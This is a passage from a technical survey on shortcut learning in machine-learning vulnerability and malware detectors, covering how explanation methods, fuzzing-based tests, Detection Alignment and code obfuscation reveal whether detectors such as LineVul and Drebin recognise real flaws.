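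In some snippets, preprocessing removes the information the detector needs to recognize the flaw. Replacing 10 with `INT0` hides the buffer's size, and cutting each snippet to 50 tokens can remove the definition of the string that the program copies into the buffer. The detector then can't determine from the input whether the string fits, but the snippet keeps its label. The detector can predict such labels better than chance only by using other features that correlate with them.

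Arp and colleagues also show that a model may learn better features once a shortcut is gone. They tested two systems that identify the author of a program from its style, using 1,632 competition entries by 204 programmers. Many contestants paste the same personal template into every entry, including functions they never call. Removing this unused code from the test files lowered accuracy by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the two systems, accuracy was only 6% and 7% lower than at the start.

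### How package names rival malware detectors

Malware researchers often collect benign and malicious apps from different places, so a detector can learn to recognise the source. Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, and trained a linear classifier on Drebin's features. The web address `play.google.com` became one of the five strongest signs of a benign app. When they took the malware from Google Play too, the share of malicious apps the classifier detected fell from 96.4% to 84.6%.

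Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, tested whether shortcuts remain after researchers remove the known biases. They collected 115,558 Google Play apps from 2011 to 2023, with equal numbers of benign and malicious apps for each year. They kept one version of each app and counted it as malicious only if at least five antivirus programs flagged it, and as benign only if none did. They then trained six well-known detectors, including Drebin, on two years of apps and tested them on the next two, repeating this for ten starting years.

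SIM is a deliberately naive classifier, built for comparison, that uses only package names. A package is a named group of classes in an Android app, such as `com.example.game`, and developers can rename it without changing what the app does. On average, SIM's F1 score was only about 5% below that of Drebin, the best detector overall. When trained on apps from 2018 and 2019 and tested on apps from 2020 and 2021, SIM beat all six detectors.

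The choice of years mattered more than the choice of detector. The average F1 score of the six detectors ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% depending on the starting year, but within the same test the detectors usually scored within a few points of each other. They also tended to misclassify the same apps. Tegegn and Rubin conclude that the results depend largely on the dataset rather than on the features a detector uses.

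They also repeated the tests with malware from VirusShare, a different collection, and benign apps from Google Play. The malicious apps averaged 7.3 MB and the benign ones 17.5 MB. A classifier that used only file size reached an average precision of 72.3% on this mixed data. When all apps came from Google Play, it reached 51.6%, and guessing would give about 50%. Almost all the detectors also scored higher on the mixed data.

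SIM doesn't analyse what the code does, so Tegegn and Rubin are right that a similar score from another detector is poor evidence that the detector recognises malicious behaviour. But SIM's success doesn't prove that Drebin or the other detectors rely on equivalent shortcuts, just as a good score from word counts doesn't prove that LineVul does. Package names can also be informative for a legitimate reason, since several malicious apps may contain the same harmful library under the same name.

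### Four combinations of detector and explanation

An explanation adds a second source of error, because it may or may not show what the detector used. This gives four cases:

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector uses the flaw** | Highlights the flaw, so the auditor starts in the right place | Highlights other code, so the auditor may dismiss a correct alarm |
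| **Detector uses a shortcut** | Highlights the shortcut, which doesn't help the auditor find the flaw but shows the developer what went wrong | May highlight the flaw, so the auditor trusts the detector too much |

In the `play.google.com` example, the linear classifier's weights faithfully showed that it relied on a shortcut, so the researchers could see the problem and change the data. An analyst who wanted to know whether a particular app was malicious would have learned nothing from the same feature. This is why Arp and colleagues recommend explanation methods for checking detectors, even though the explanations can be hard to interpret.

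An unfaithful explanation is most deceptive when it happens to highlight the flaw, like the earlier heatmap that marks `malloc(strlen(input))` when the detector used only the function's name. This could happen regularly if the explanation method tends to highlight memory operations regardless of what the detector used. After seeing a few such explanations, the auditor may stop checking functions that the detector labels safe and miss the same mistake in a function called `copy_name`. The detector would also keep flagging `flawed_strdup` after the repair, and the explanation would highlight the corrected line.

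A heatmap can't show whether a detector uses the flaw or a shortcut, because the explanation itself may be unfaithful. A highlight on the flaw could come from a detector that uses the flaw or from an unfaithful explanation of one that uses a shortcut. Likewise, a highlight on the function's name could be a faithful explanation of a shortcut or an unfaithful explanation of a good detector. Editing the code gives more information. If renaming the function lowers the score, the detector was using the name. The detector didn't need the flaw if the score stays high after the missing `+ 1` is added.

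The table also holds only if the flaw and the shortcut are in different places, which isn't always true. For example, a detector might flag every function that calls `strcpy`. A faithful heatmap for `flawed_strdup` would highlight line 4, where the overflow happens, and renaming the function would change nothing. Both results suggest a good detector. Only the edit that removes the flaw exposes the shortcut, because the repaired function still calls `strcpy` and the detector would still flag it.

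### How far the highlights overlap with flaws

*Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?*, a 2023 study led by Steenhoek, measured how often high attribution scores fall on code that could cause a flaw. It covers four transformer detectors, including LineVul, and four datasets. The researchers marked potentially vulnerable statements in each function, such as calls to `malloc` or `strcpy`, array accesses and divisions. If these statements contained k tokens, they took the k tokens with the highest attribution scores and calculated

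$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap B|}{|M \cup B|},$$

where M is the set of top-scored tokens and B the set of tokens in potentially vulnerable statements. If both sets have 20 tokens and share five, the overlap is 5/35, or 14%. The researchers averaged the result over four attribution methods.

The median overlap was between 10% and 20% for every detector and dataset. Because the two sets are the same size, roughly 18% to 33% of the top-scored tokens were in potentially vulnerable statements. This may be no better than chance, since picking tokens at random would give an overlap of about 14% if such statements made up a quarter of a function.

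The overlap was even lower for whole paths to a flaw. One of the datasets, D2A, takes its labels from the static analysis tool Infer, which also reports the sequence of statements leading to each suspected bug. Training on D2A should therefore strongly favor learning these paths. The median overlap was 5% or less, so fewer than one in ten of the top-scored tokens were on the reported path.

The researchers suggest that the detectors often focused on spurious features, but acknowledge that attribution methods may not be faithful, so a low overlap could also come from a good detector with bad explanations. A high overlap would have been ambiguous too, because potentially vulnerable statements are common in safe code. In D2A, safe and vulnerable functions each have about 111 of these statements. In BigVul, vulnerable functions average 146 and safe ones 50, so a detector could do fairly well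 just by responding to the number of such statements.

The 2022 study by Steenhoek and colleagues looked at what detectors highlight instead. They took the ten highest-scoring lines in each function for seven detectors and noticed many loops, conditions, function signatures, memory operations and error messages. They then checked how much more common certain keywords were in the highlighted lines than in the functions as a whole:

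| Keyword | Frequency in highlighted lines, relative to the whole function |
|---|---|
| `error` | 2.79 |
| `print` | 1.78 |
| `alloc` | 1.52 |
| `for` | 1.47 |
| `memset` | 1.39 |
| `memcpy` | 1.21 |
| `while` | 1.12 |
| `if` | 1.10 |

Conditions appear in the highlights mostly because they are common throughout the code. The keyword `if` is only 10% more frequent in the highlights than elsewhere. Error messages are overrepresented much more strongly. Part of this may come from the explanation rather than the detector, because Steenhoek and colleagues summed the token scores in each line. As shown earlier, summing favours long lines, and error messages and function signatures are often long.

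In one example, LineVul correctly flagged an FFmpeg function that allocates memory for a name and fails to free it. The top ten highlighted lines included the function's signature, two lines that return error codes, and a condition, but not the allocation. In another, LineVul flagged a safe function that decodes images, and the highlights again included the signature, error messages and conditions. An auditor couldn't have told the correct alarm from the false one by the kinds of lines highlighted.

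Steenhoek and colleagues also found cases where a transformer correctly flagged a function even though its input was cut off before the cause of the flaw. The transformer must have relied on something else in these cases, which is clear even without an attribution method.

What a detector learns also depends partly on chance. Steenhoek and colleagues trained each of nine detectors three times on Devign, changing only the random seed. On average, 34.9% of the test functions got different verdicts across the three runs. An explanation of one trained detector may therefore not apply after retraining, even if the data and design stay the same.

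### What happens when the flaw is removed

Das and colleagues avoided the question of faithfulness by editing the code and checking whether the detector's verdict changed. They trained five detectors on SARD, a collection of test programs whose comments mark each flaw and its repair. They then wrote rules to find ten kinds of flaw in the code and made two types of edit, one that kept the flaw and one that removed it.

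For example, one SARD program reserves 10 bytes for a buffer and copies 40 bytes into it, assuming four-byte integers. The overflow remains if the buffer is shrunk to 9 bytes or the program copies 41, but disappears if the buffer is enlarged to 40 bytes or the program copies only 10. Das and colleagues manually checked the edits in a sample of 363 of the 6,525 files.

A detector that understood the flaw would keep its verdict after the first type of edit and change it after the second. The table averages their results over the kinds of flaw:

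| Detector | Verdict changed although the flaw remained | Verdict stayed "vulnerable" after the flaw was gone |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 1% | 72% |
| ReVeal | 1% | 90% |
| DeepDFA | 2% | 89% |
| LineVul | 0% | 100% |
| SySeVR | 6% | 70% |
| **Average** | **2%** | **84%** |

The 2% is not enough to show robustness, because a detector could score 0% by labelling every function vulnerable, or by using only the function's name, which these edits don't change. In the buffer example, both types of edit change a single number, so a detector that ignores numbers would give the same label each time. It would be right when the overflow remained and wrong when it was gone. The 84% is more informative because a detector can't get a low figure there without responding to the edit that removes the flaw. LineVul has a perfect result in the first column but the worst possible result in the second.

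However, a low figure in the second column isn't enough by itself. SySeVR changed 92% of its verdicts when Das and colleagues removed a double free, a flaw in which a program releases the same memory twice. But it also changed 36% when the double free remained, so some of its apparent success came from reacting to edits in general.

Das and colleagues conclude that in most cases the detectors' original predictions weren't based on the targeted flaws. The test supports a slightly weaker claim, that the detectors reached the same verdict without the flaw. A score could fall from 0.99 to 0.70 after the repair and still be above the threshold. A detector might also use both the flaw and a shortcut, either of which would be enough, like the two redundant features in the earlier example. The practical problem for an auditor is much the same, because the detector still raises the alarm after the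 repair. SARD programs are also simpler than most real software, but StarCoder2 tends to give both versions of a PrimeVul function the same label, which suggests that real code doesn't make the task easier.

Das and colleagues also tested spurious features directly. For the graph-based detectors, they inserted either an empty print statement or a branch that can never run, `if(0==1) return;`, at the start of every function. For the token-based detectors, they changed the formatting or replaced names with neutral placeholders.

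- The branch lowered DeepWukong's recall by 29% and ReVeal's by 21%.
- The print statement lowered ReVeal's recall by 18% but barely affected DeepWukong, which uses only control and data dependencies.
- Neither edit had much effect on DeepDFA, which uses only data flow.
- Neutral names lowered LineVul's precision by 68%. SySeVR, which already replaces names before training, lost 7%.
- Formatting changed the results of LineVul and SySeVR by less than 1%.

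The effect of the impossible branch probably comes from how SARD's programs were written. In 326 files, the "repaired" version contains a condition that can never be true, such as `if(5!=5)`, which stops the program from reaching the dangerous call. A detector trained on these files can learn to treat an impossible condition as a sign of safe code, and then miss a vulnerable function where such a condition doesn't block the dangerous call. ReVeal was also affected on the FFmpeg and QEMU data, so this artefact may not be the only cause. A faithful explanation of such a wrong prediction would highlight a branch that never runs. This wouldn't help an auditor, but it could lead the detector's developers to the 326 files. Das and colleagues recommend leaving such conditions out of synthetic repairs or removing them before training.

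## How explanations are tested against real flaws

An expert must already know the flaw to check a heatmap by hand, so researchers who compare explanation methods over many functions use automatic tests. Some tests rerun the detector without the highlighted code. Others use evidence from outside the detector, such as a crash or a security patch. The two kinds of test often rank the same methods differently.

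### Rerunning the detector without the highlighted code

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, introduced descriptive accuracy as a test for security detectors. They remove the k highest-scoring features from the input and record how strongly the detector still supports its original verdict c:

$$f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0)_c.$$

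If the explanation found the features that mattered, this value falls quickly as k grows. Ganz and colleagues instead report the drop in the detector's performance after removing the ten highest-scoring lines, so a higher number is better. The examples below also use the drop.

An analyst can only read a limited number of highlights, so Warnecke and colleagues also measure sparsity. They scale the attribution scores to run from −1 to 1 and calculate the share that lies within a distance r of zero:

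$$\mathrm{MAZ}(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(x)\,dx,$$

where h is the normalised histogram of the scores and MAZ stands for "mass around zero". In a sparse explanation, most scores are close to zero, so MAZ rises steeply at small r. For one malicious Android app, layer-wise relevance propagation gave only 14 features a score above 0.2. LEMNA, which fits several linear models at once, gave 2,048.

An explanation has to be measured both on whether it includes the important features and on whether it is sparse. Marking every feature as relevant would satisfy only the first measure, and marking just three meaningless features would satisfy only the second.

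Even combined, tests of explanation methods can't always show an auditor which explanation to follow. On VulDeePecker, LIME and integrated gradients were almost tied for the best descriptive accuracy among six methods. But for one buffer overflow in the dataset, integrated gradients highlighted a call to `wmemset`, while LIME highlighted a call to `memmove` and counted `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability.

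More seriously, a shortcut can pass both tests. Suppose a detector gives `flawed_strdup` a score of 0.93 but would give it 0.05 without the word `flawed`.

| Highlighted code | Score before removal | Score after removal | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| `flawed` in the function's name | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| `malloc(strlen(input))` | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |

Both heatmaps are sparse, and the one that marks the function's name has by far the better descriptive accuracy. This is the right result for a measure of faithfulness, since the detector did use the name, but it would mislead anyone choosing an explanation method to find flaws. Ganz and colleagues compare this to a model that uses water to distinguish boats from cars. Removing the water from the pictures ruins the model's performance, so an explanation that highlights water gets a high score, although water isn't part of a boat. They trace the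 problem to using the same model both to produce the highlights and to evaluate them.

A low result is also ambiguous. Removing a feature that the detector uses may barely change its output if a redundant feature remains, as in the earlier example. Ganz and colleagues note that a detector that generalises well may also work without its top features.

### Steering a fuzzer towards the highlighted lines

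Ganz and colleagues replaced the detector as judge with a fuzzer, the crash-finding tool described earlier. Their test has three steps:

1. The explanation method picks the ten highest-scoring lines in a vulnerable function.
2. AFLGo, a fuzzer that can aim at chosen lines, runs for an hour and favours inputs that bring the program closer to them.
3. A debugger replays each crash with a breakpoint on every highlighted line, which shows which of these lines the program ran before it crashed.

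The tests covered 65 vulnerable versions of libxml2, 69 of the Flash library Libming and eight of the image library Giflib, with every run repeated five times. The programs were also compiled with a sanitizer, which makes a program crash on illegal memory accesses that might otherwise go unnoticed.

They then calculated three measures:

- **Crashes per path** is the number of distinct crashes divided by the number of distinct routes through the program that the fuzzer found. Without this division, random highlights could do well just by sending the fuzzer all over the program.
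- **Breakpoint hits** is the share of highlighted lines that run when the crash is replayed.
- **Crash distance** is how far the program runs between a highlighted line and the crash. Ganz and colleagues define it in executed statements but report it in seconds.

| Source of the highlighted lines | Breakpoint hits | Crash distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random lines | 8.21% | 0.124 s |
| GradCAM | 9.26% | 0.097 s |
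| LineVul | 9.97% | 0.084 s |
| PGExplainer | 10.04% | 0.088 s |
| VulDeeLocator | 10.54% | 0.094 s |
| SmoothGrad | 11.06% | 0.077 s |
| GNNExplainer | 15.48% | 0.084 s |

LineVul and VulDeeLocator are detectors with built-in explanations, while the other methods explain verdicts by Devign and ReVeal. PGExplainer resembles GNNExplainer but trains a second network to predict which edges matter. On average, about 1.5 of GNNExplainer's ten lines ran before the crash, compared with 1.0 for LineVul and 0.8 for random lines. The random lines are a fairly strong baseline because they came from functions known to contain a bug. All the methods beat this baseline, but only by small margins, and about 85% of the lines highlighted by the best method played no part in the crash.

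These results contradict the tests that rely on the detector. LineVul's descriptive accuracy was up to 400% better than that of the separate explanation methods, but its share of breakpoint hits was close to that of random lines. GNNExplainer had the most hits, although it was among the least sparse methods. Removing the allocation line that GNNExplainer highlighted in the libxml2 flaw didn't stop ReVeal from flagging the code, so a correct highlight scored poorly on descriptive accuracy.

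GNNExplainer wasn't reliably the best either. Ganz and colleagues fitted the curve a·log(t) + b to crashes per path over time t, where a larger a means the fuzzer's success grew faster. On libxml2, GNNExplainer's a was 0.48 with Devign but only 0.21 with ReVeal, compared with 0.25 for random lines. The choice of explanation method therefore depends on the detector.

The test only covers flaws that a fuzzer can reach and that crash the program. It would not cover a missing permission check that exposes every user's data while the program runs normally. Ganz and colleagues argue that detectors and fuzzers find largely the same kinds of flaw, so a sample of crashes is enough to compare explanation methods. When a program has few known bugs or there is little time for fuzzing, they recommend checking samples by hand rather than relying on descriptive accuracy.

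A breakpoint hit also doesn't mean that the line caused the crash. With a sanitizer, `flawed_strdup` crashes on line 4 for any input string. A debugger normally treats a breakpoint on a function's first line as a stop on entry, so a heatmap that marks only the function's name would get a hit rate of 100%. Its crash distance would also be short because the function has only six lines, so the shortcut that passed the first test could pass this one too.

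### Detection Alignment

Another approach is to compare the heatmap with lines that a dataset marks as vulnerable. Pintore and colleagues proposed Detection Alignment for this purpose:

$$\text{Detection Alignment} = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}.$$

Here r_l is the attribution score of line l, rescaled from 0 to 1, and g_l is 1 if the line is marked vulnerable and 0 otherwise. A heatmap that gives 1 to every vulnerable line and 0 to the rest gets a perfect result of 1.

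They trained three transformer detectors on each of three datasets and tested them all on BigVul's vulnerable functions. The table shows four of these detectors, with Detection Alignment for three ways of computing the heatmap:

| Detector and training data | F1 score | First-layer attention | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, BigVul | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
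| LineVul, BigVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| CodeT5, BigVul | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| CodeT5, Devign | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.138 |

LineVul and CodeT5 classify BigVul's functions very well, but the lines highlighted to explain their predictions barely match the lines marked as flawed. Pintore and colleagues conclude that most of the correct predictions depend mainly on lines outside the flaw.

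One of their examples is a function from the version-control program Git, which joins directory names and a file name into a path. This is the first part of it:

```c
 1  char *path_name(const struct name_path *path, const char *name)
        ...
 5      int nlen = strlen(name);
 6      int len = nlen + 1;
        ...
 8      for (p = path; p; p = p->up) {
 9          if (p->elem_len)
10              len += p->elem_len + 1;
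11      }
12      n = xmalloc(len);
13      m = n + len - (nlen + 1);
14      strcpy(m, name);
```

BigVul marks only line 14 as vulnerable. A CodeBERT detector trained on Devign flagged the function, and line 14 got a score of 0.3538. The numerator is therefore 0.3538. The denominator is 8.3921, of which 1 comes from line 14 and 7.3921 from the other 22 lines. The result is

$$\frac{0.3538}{8.3921} \approx 0.042.$$

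The other lines average 0.336, so the marked line scored about the same as a typical line. A call to `memcpy` further down was among the highest-scoring lines. Pintore and colleagues point out that `memcpy` occurs 766 times in Devign's vulnerable functions and `strcpy` in only 36 of them, and suspect that the detector learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerabilities. The counts alone don't establish this, because `memcpy` may be just as common in safe functions.

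### How to read a low Detection Alignment

Detection Alignment can be low even when the heatmap would lead an auditor straight to the flaw. Suppose a function has 20 lines, its one vulnerable line scores 1 and the others average 0.3. The result is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 19 \times 0.3} = \frac{1}{6.7} \approx 0.15,$$

although the right line ranks first. In a function with 100 lines, the same pattern gives 0.03. Pintore and colleagues are right that most of the attribution in such a heatmap falls on other lines, but an auditor who starts with the top line would find the flaw immediately. A result of about 0.1 could come from a diffuse heatmap with the right line on top or from one that ranks the wrong lines first. The study also gives no result for random highlights. In the 20-line function, giving every line a score of 1 would produce 0.05.

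Pintore and colleagues also give a result of zero to every vulnerable function that the detector misses. The average is therefore

$$\text{share of vulnerable functions flagged} \times \text{average result on those functions}.$$

If two detectors have equally good heatmaps, but one finds every vulnerable function and the other finds half, the second gets half the Detection Alignment. A detector that flags every function avoids the zeros given for missed vulnerable functions. Fewer than 6% of the test functions are vulnerable, so flagging every function would give an F1 score of about 0.11, close to the 0.10 to 0.13 of the detectors trained on Devign. Their relatively high Detection Alignment may therefore come partly from flagging many functions. This can't fully explain the difference, because the BigVul-trained CodeT5 has an F1 score of 0.93 and so must have found at least 87% of the vulnerable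 functions. Ignoring the ones it missed would raise its result for integrated gradients from 0.078 to at most about 0.09, still well below 0.138.

### When a patch marks the wrong lines

BigVul takes its vulnerable lines from security patches, and the lines that a patch changes aren't always the flaw. Git's `path_name` is an example. Red Hat's *CVE-2016-2315 CVE-2016-2324 git* (2016) describes two flaws in this function:

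- Lines 5 and 6 store lengths in an `int`, which is too small for very long names (CVE-2016-2315).
- The loop on lines 8–11 adds up lengths until the total can wrap round (CVE-2016-2324).

A bug report for the Linux distribution Gentoo gives a worked example of the second flaw. Path components with lengths of 2³¹ − 5, 2³¹ − 5 and 20 add up to 2³² + 10, which an `int` stores as 10, so line 12 reserves far too little memory.

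Neither description places the error on line 14. The label there matches a change in King's *prefer memcpy to strcpy* (2015), which replaced `strcpy(m, name)` with `memcpy(m, name, nlen + 1)` and left the rest of the function unchanged. King presented the change as a way to make the code clearer and easier to audit, but Debian later shipped it as the patch for CVE-2016-2315. It helps with the first flaw, because the program no longer copies more of the name than it allowed for, but it doesn't stop the total from overflowing in the loop. Git's developers later removed `path_name`, according to a message archived by Openwall (2016).

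A heatmap that gave lines 5 and 6 a score of 1 and every other line 0 would mark exactly the declarations that Red Hat names for the first flaw, but its Detection Alignment would be 0/3 = 0. A heatmap that marked only line 14 would get a perfect 1. Line 14 is a defensible choice, since an overlong name would overflow the buffer there, but it is the only answer the measure counts as correct.

If only deleted lines count as vulnerable, a function whose patch only adds code, such as the libxml2 one, has no lines labeled vulnerable. Some researchers therefore also label lines that depend on the changed ones, which includes more of the flaw but also more unrelated code.

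The labels of whole functions matter even more, because if a function isn't vulnerable, its marked lines can't show whether a heatmap highlights the flaw. The manual checks described earlier found that most of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels were wrong, so low Detection Alignment on BigVul is weaker evidence against the detectors than it first appears.

### Lines that trigger a flaw and lines that fix it

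Artificial test programs avoid some of these problems because their flaws are deliberate. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests ten explanation methods on seven detectors, using programs from SARD and real functions from BigVul. It distinguishes the lines that trigger a flaw from the lines that a repair changes. In one SARD program, a call to `memmove` reads about 100 characters from a buffer that holds 50, and the repair makes the buffer larger. The call triggers the flaw, but the repair leaves it unchanged, so relying on the call would do little to help a detector learn to tell the two versions apart.

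Coverage is the share of the relevant lines that an explanation highlights. Fidelity, a form of descriptive accuracy, is the average drop in the detector's output when the highlighted code is masked. For the detector IVDetect on SARD, GNNExplainer had a fidelity of 74–92% with one to seven highlighted nodes. Its highlights covered 7–64% of the triggering lines and 18–66% of the fixing lines.

Of the five methods for graph-based detectors, GradCAM covered the most triggering lines, up to about 80% for DeepWukong. The other four usually did worse than random highlights. DeepLift, which compares the network's internal values with those for a reference input, had the highest fidelity for DeepWukong and ReVeal but covered fewer triggering lines than random highlights.

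Highlighting only a few tokens limits coverage. On BigVul, seven highlighted tokens could cover at most 30% of the tokens in the fixing lines for one token-based detector. SHAP, the best method there, covered 9%, less than a third of that maximum, while random tokens covered 5%.

Cheng and colleagues also retrained ReVeal on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions that were nearly identical apart from the lines changed in the fix. With seven highlighted nodes, GradCAM's coverage of these lines rose from 40% to 68%, while its fidelity fell from 45% to 21%. Anyone judging the explanations by fidelity alone would have concluded that they had become worse.

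To find out how much of the problem came from the detectors themselves, Cheng and colleagues repaired vulnerable SARD programs in new ways. In the `memmove` example, they reduced the number of copied characters instead of enlarging the buffer. The detectors correctly labelled only 10–32% of these repairs as safe, 55 to 87 percentage points less than for the usual repairs. The detectors had evidently learned to recognise SARD's standard repairs, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of their predictions might not locate the flaw.

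Another of their results is harder to interpret. They masked one to three random nodes or tokens at a time. Depending on the detector, 43–90% of the masks that changed a "vulnerable" verdict to "safe" touched neither triggering nor fixing lines. But most code in a function belongs to neither group, so random masks would usually miss both. We would need to compare this figure with the share of all random masks that missed both.

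### Good detection with poor localisation in Java

In *Can explainability and deep-learning be used for localizing vulnerabilities in source code?*, Marchetto (2024) tested whether models that detect vulnerabilities better also highlight the vulnerable code more accurately. The dataset contained 20,155 Java functions, 2,467 of them vulnerable. Marchetto trained VulDeePecker and the transformer JavaBERT on part of it and used SHAP to score the tokens in a sample of functions. The main rule for highlighting code was to average the token scores in each statement, then select every statement that scored at least 60% of the function's average. Statements that a security patch had deleted counted as vulnerable.

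The results are in balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, so guessing gives 50%. The last column uses the highest absolute token score in each statement instead of the average.

| Detector | Finding vulnerable functions | Finding vulnerable statements, average score | Finding vulnerable statements, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 67% | 51% | 53% |
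| JavaBERT | 95% | 56% | 51% |

JavaBERT scored 95% at finding vulnerable functions, much better than VulDeePecker, but its highlights were hardly better than guessing. The 95% score depends on training and testing with the same dataset, and a version trained on other Java code reached only 53%.

Marchetto saw some promise in how close the selected statements usually were to the vulnerable ones. With JavaBERT, the nearest was five or six statements away on average. But the rules selected about half of all statements. Selecting that many at random would put the nearest one only about 1.3 statements away from a vulnerable statement they missed, ignoring the ends of functions. SHAP also gave no meaningful score to over 40% of the statements, especially in very long code, which may have increased the distance. Even so, the average doesn't show that SHAP led close to the flaw.

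### Where the tests disagree

The fuzzing test and the coverage test rank the same methods in almost opposite order. Ganz and colleagues found that GNNExplainer had the most breakpoint hits of any explanation method and GradCAM the fewest. Cheng and colleagues found that GradCAM covered the most triggering lines and that GNNExplainer was usually worse than random. Both studies included Devign and ReVeal, so different detector designs can't fully explain the reversal.

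The two studies trained their detectors on different data and counted different things as correct. In the fuzzing test, a highlighted line is correct if it runs before a crash in a real library, even if it only declares a variable. In the coverage test, only the statement that triggers the flaw is correct, and most of the programs are short and artificial. A method could do well on the fuzzing test by highlighting the start of each function and still miss every triggering line. An auditor would find the fuzzing results more useful for tracing the route to a crash and the coverage results more useful for finding the dangerous operation. Neither study shows that one explanation method is best for vulnerability detection in general.

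In both studies, highlighted lines that had a large effect on the detector were not reliably part of the flaw.

A model trained directly on labelled lines can do much better at finding them. In *X-LocVul*, Le and Huynh (2026) used CodeT5 to generate the line it predicted to be vulnerable, then picked the most similar line in the source code. This second step was necessary because 90.83% of the generated lines didn't exactly match any line in the function. They picked the labelled line in 83.79% of cases. They no longer have the list of functions used for training and testing, so nobody can check how well they separated the two sets.

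Le and Huynh warn that although picking an existing line guarantees that it is in the function, it may still be the wrong line. In their system, UniXCoder flags the function and a separate model, CodeT5, then looks for the line. Even if CodeT5 finds the right line, UniXCoder may have used a shortcut rather than the flaw.

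## What obfuscation does to verdicts and highlighted code

The tests described so far mostly explained verdicts on code as its developers wrote it. An auditor may also receive obfuscated code. Developers obfuscate programs to make them harder to copy, and malware authors do it to hide what a program does. If T is a semantics-preserving transformation, the rewritten program T(x) has the same flaws as the original x, so a detector that recognised flaws in any form would satisfy

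$$f(T(x)) = f(x).$$

If the two scores differ, either the detector relied on something other than the flaw, or it used the flaw but can't recognise it in its new form. These failures need different remedies, and the difference in scores alone doesn't show which occurred.

### How a rewrite reaches the score and the heatmap

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, sort obfuscation into three classes:

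- **Layout** obfuscation changes names, comments, spacing or the choice of syntax. Li and colleagues also include rewriting part of a program in another language, although this changes much more than its appearance.
- **Data-flow** obfuscation changes how a program stores and calculates values, for example by replacing a constant with an arithmetic expression.
- **Control-flow** obfuscation changes the route through the program. It may add branches that never run, or use virtualisation, which replaces the code with a list of invented instructions and an interpreter that carries them out.

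Suppose an obfuscator renames everything in `flawed_strdup` to random strings. A token-based detector receives different tokens, and more of them, because random names split into more pieces. The program graph keeps its shape, so a graph-based detector that replaces names with placeholders receives the same input. The missing byte is still on line 3, but if an explanation tool ranks lines by adding up their token scores, the extra tokens can change the ranking even if the verdict stays the same.

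Data-flow obfuscation could pass the string's length through extra variables before it reaches `malloc`. The tokens `strlen` and `malloc` remain, but the path between them in the graph gets longer, so a graph network with a fixed number of update rounds may no longer connect the two calls. The flaw also spans more lines, and the heatmap may divide the flaw's score among them.

Virtualisation moves the order of operations into a table of numbers and replaces the visible control flow with an interpreter, a loop that reads each number and carries out the operation it stands for. This loop looks similar whatever the original program did. A heatmap can highlight an entry in the table or a line of the interpreter, but the line `malloc(strlen(input))` no longer exists. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would point to code that the auditor can't interpret.

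All three classes can also make code longer, which could push the flaw past LineVul's input limit.

### A PHP flaw and an irrelevant matrix

*Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a very mild rewrite was enough. The software that runs PHP programs contains a C function that takes a value from a table and converts it to a floating-point number without first checking its type (CVE-2014-2020). This bug is a type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of data as another.

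LineVul correctly flagged the function as vulnerable, but it highlighted a line that creates a three-by-three matrix of zeros. The matrix is unrelated to the flaw, which is in the lines that fetch and convert a value. On the highlighted line, the tokens `float`, `{{` and `}}` received the most attention. These tokens occur together in 198 vulnerable functions and 67 clean ones in the training data.

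Only about 7% of the functions in the dataset (a version of BigVul) are labeled "vulnerable", but among functions that contain all three tokens, the share is 75%. A detector could therefore lower its training loss by treating a small matrix of numbers as a sign of vulnerability.

Imgrund and colleagues then changed some line breaks and wrote the matrix's numbers in another form. LineVul classified the changed code as clean, although the type confusion was still there, so a tool that explains only its alarms would show the auditor nothing.

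The changed verdict is better evidence than the highlight, because attention scores don't establish what LineVul relied on. The rewrite shows that the verdict depended on the code's surface form, but it doesn't show which part mattered, because the formatting of another line changed too. The printed version also writes zero as `0o0`, which standard C didn't include in 2023, so many compilers would have rejected the code.

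### Accuracy on reformatted and obfuscated code

To find out how common such failures are, Imgrund and colleagues trained five detectors on BigVul and tested them on rewritten versions of the test functions. LineVul and CodeT5+ are transformers. ReVeal and CGIN are graph networks, and CGIN is trained to separate the relevant part of each graph from incidental parts. StackLSTM extends VulDeePecker with memory that can track nested brackets.

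The mildest rewrites applied one of four published formatting styles. "Uglified" code had no comments and random variable names. The obfuscated version also had random function names, unnecessary statements and functions, and numbers written in a different notation. The table shows balanced accuracy, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Test code | LineVul | CodeT5+ | ReVeal | CGIN | StackLSTM |
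|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.09% | 94.62% | 63.57% | 61.55% | 62.79% |
| Reformatted (range over four styles) | 57.67–58.95% | 59.01–59.21% | 63.43–63.62% | 60.37–63.42% | 62.79–62.84% |
| Uglified | 50.44% | 50.67% | 62.29% | 58.02% | 61.04% |
| Obfuscated | 52.11% | 53.61% | 50.51% | 59.41% | 50.74% |
| Obfuscated, then reformatted | 40.56% | 37.14% | 50.46% | 56.12% | 50.71% |

Reformatting alone removed about four-fifths of LineVul's advantage over guessing. This is the clearest result in the table because reformatting changes only spacing and line breaks and keeps every name, call and operator. LineVul must therefore have relied heavily on layout.

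The results for obfuscated code are harder to interpret. Random names remove shortcuts, but they can also remove useful information because, as Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge, developers usually choose names for a reason. Also, if their tool wrote numbers as `0o0` throughout, some of the obfuscated test code wasn't valid C.

Random variable names and new formatting barely affected ReVeal, but full obfuscation reduced its performance to the level of guessing. The damage must therefore have come mainly from the other changes, such as the added statements, which alter the graph.

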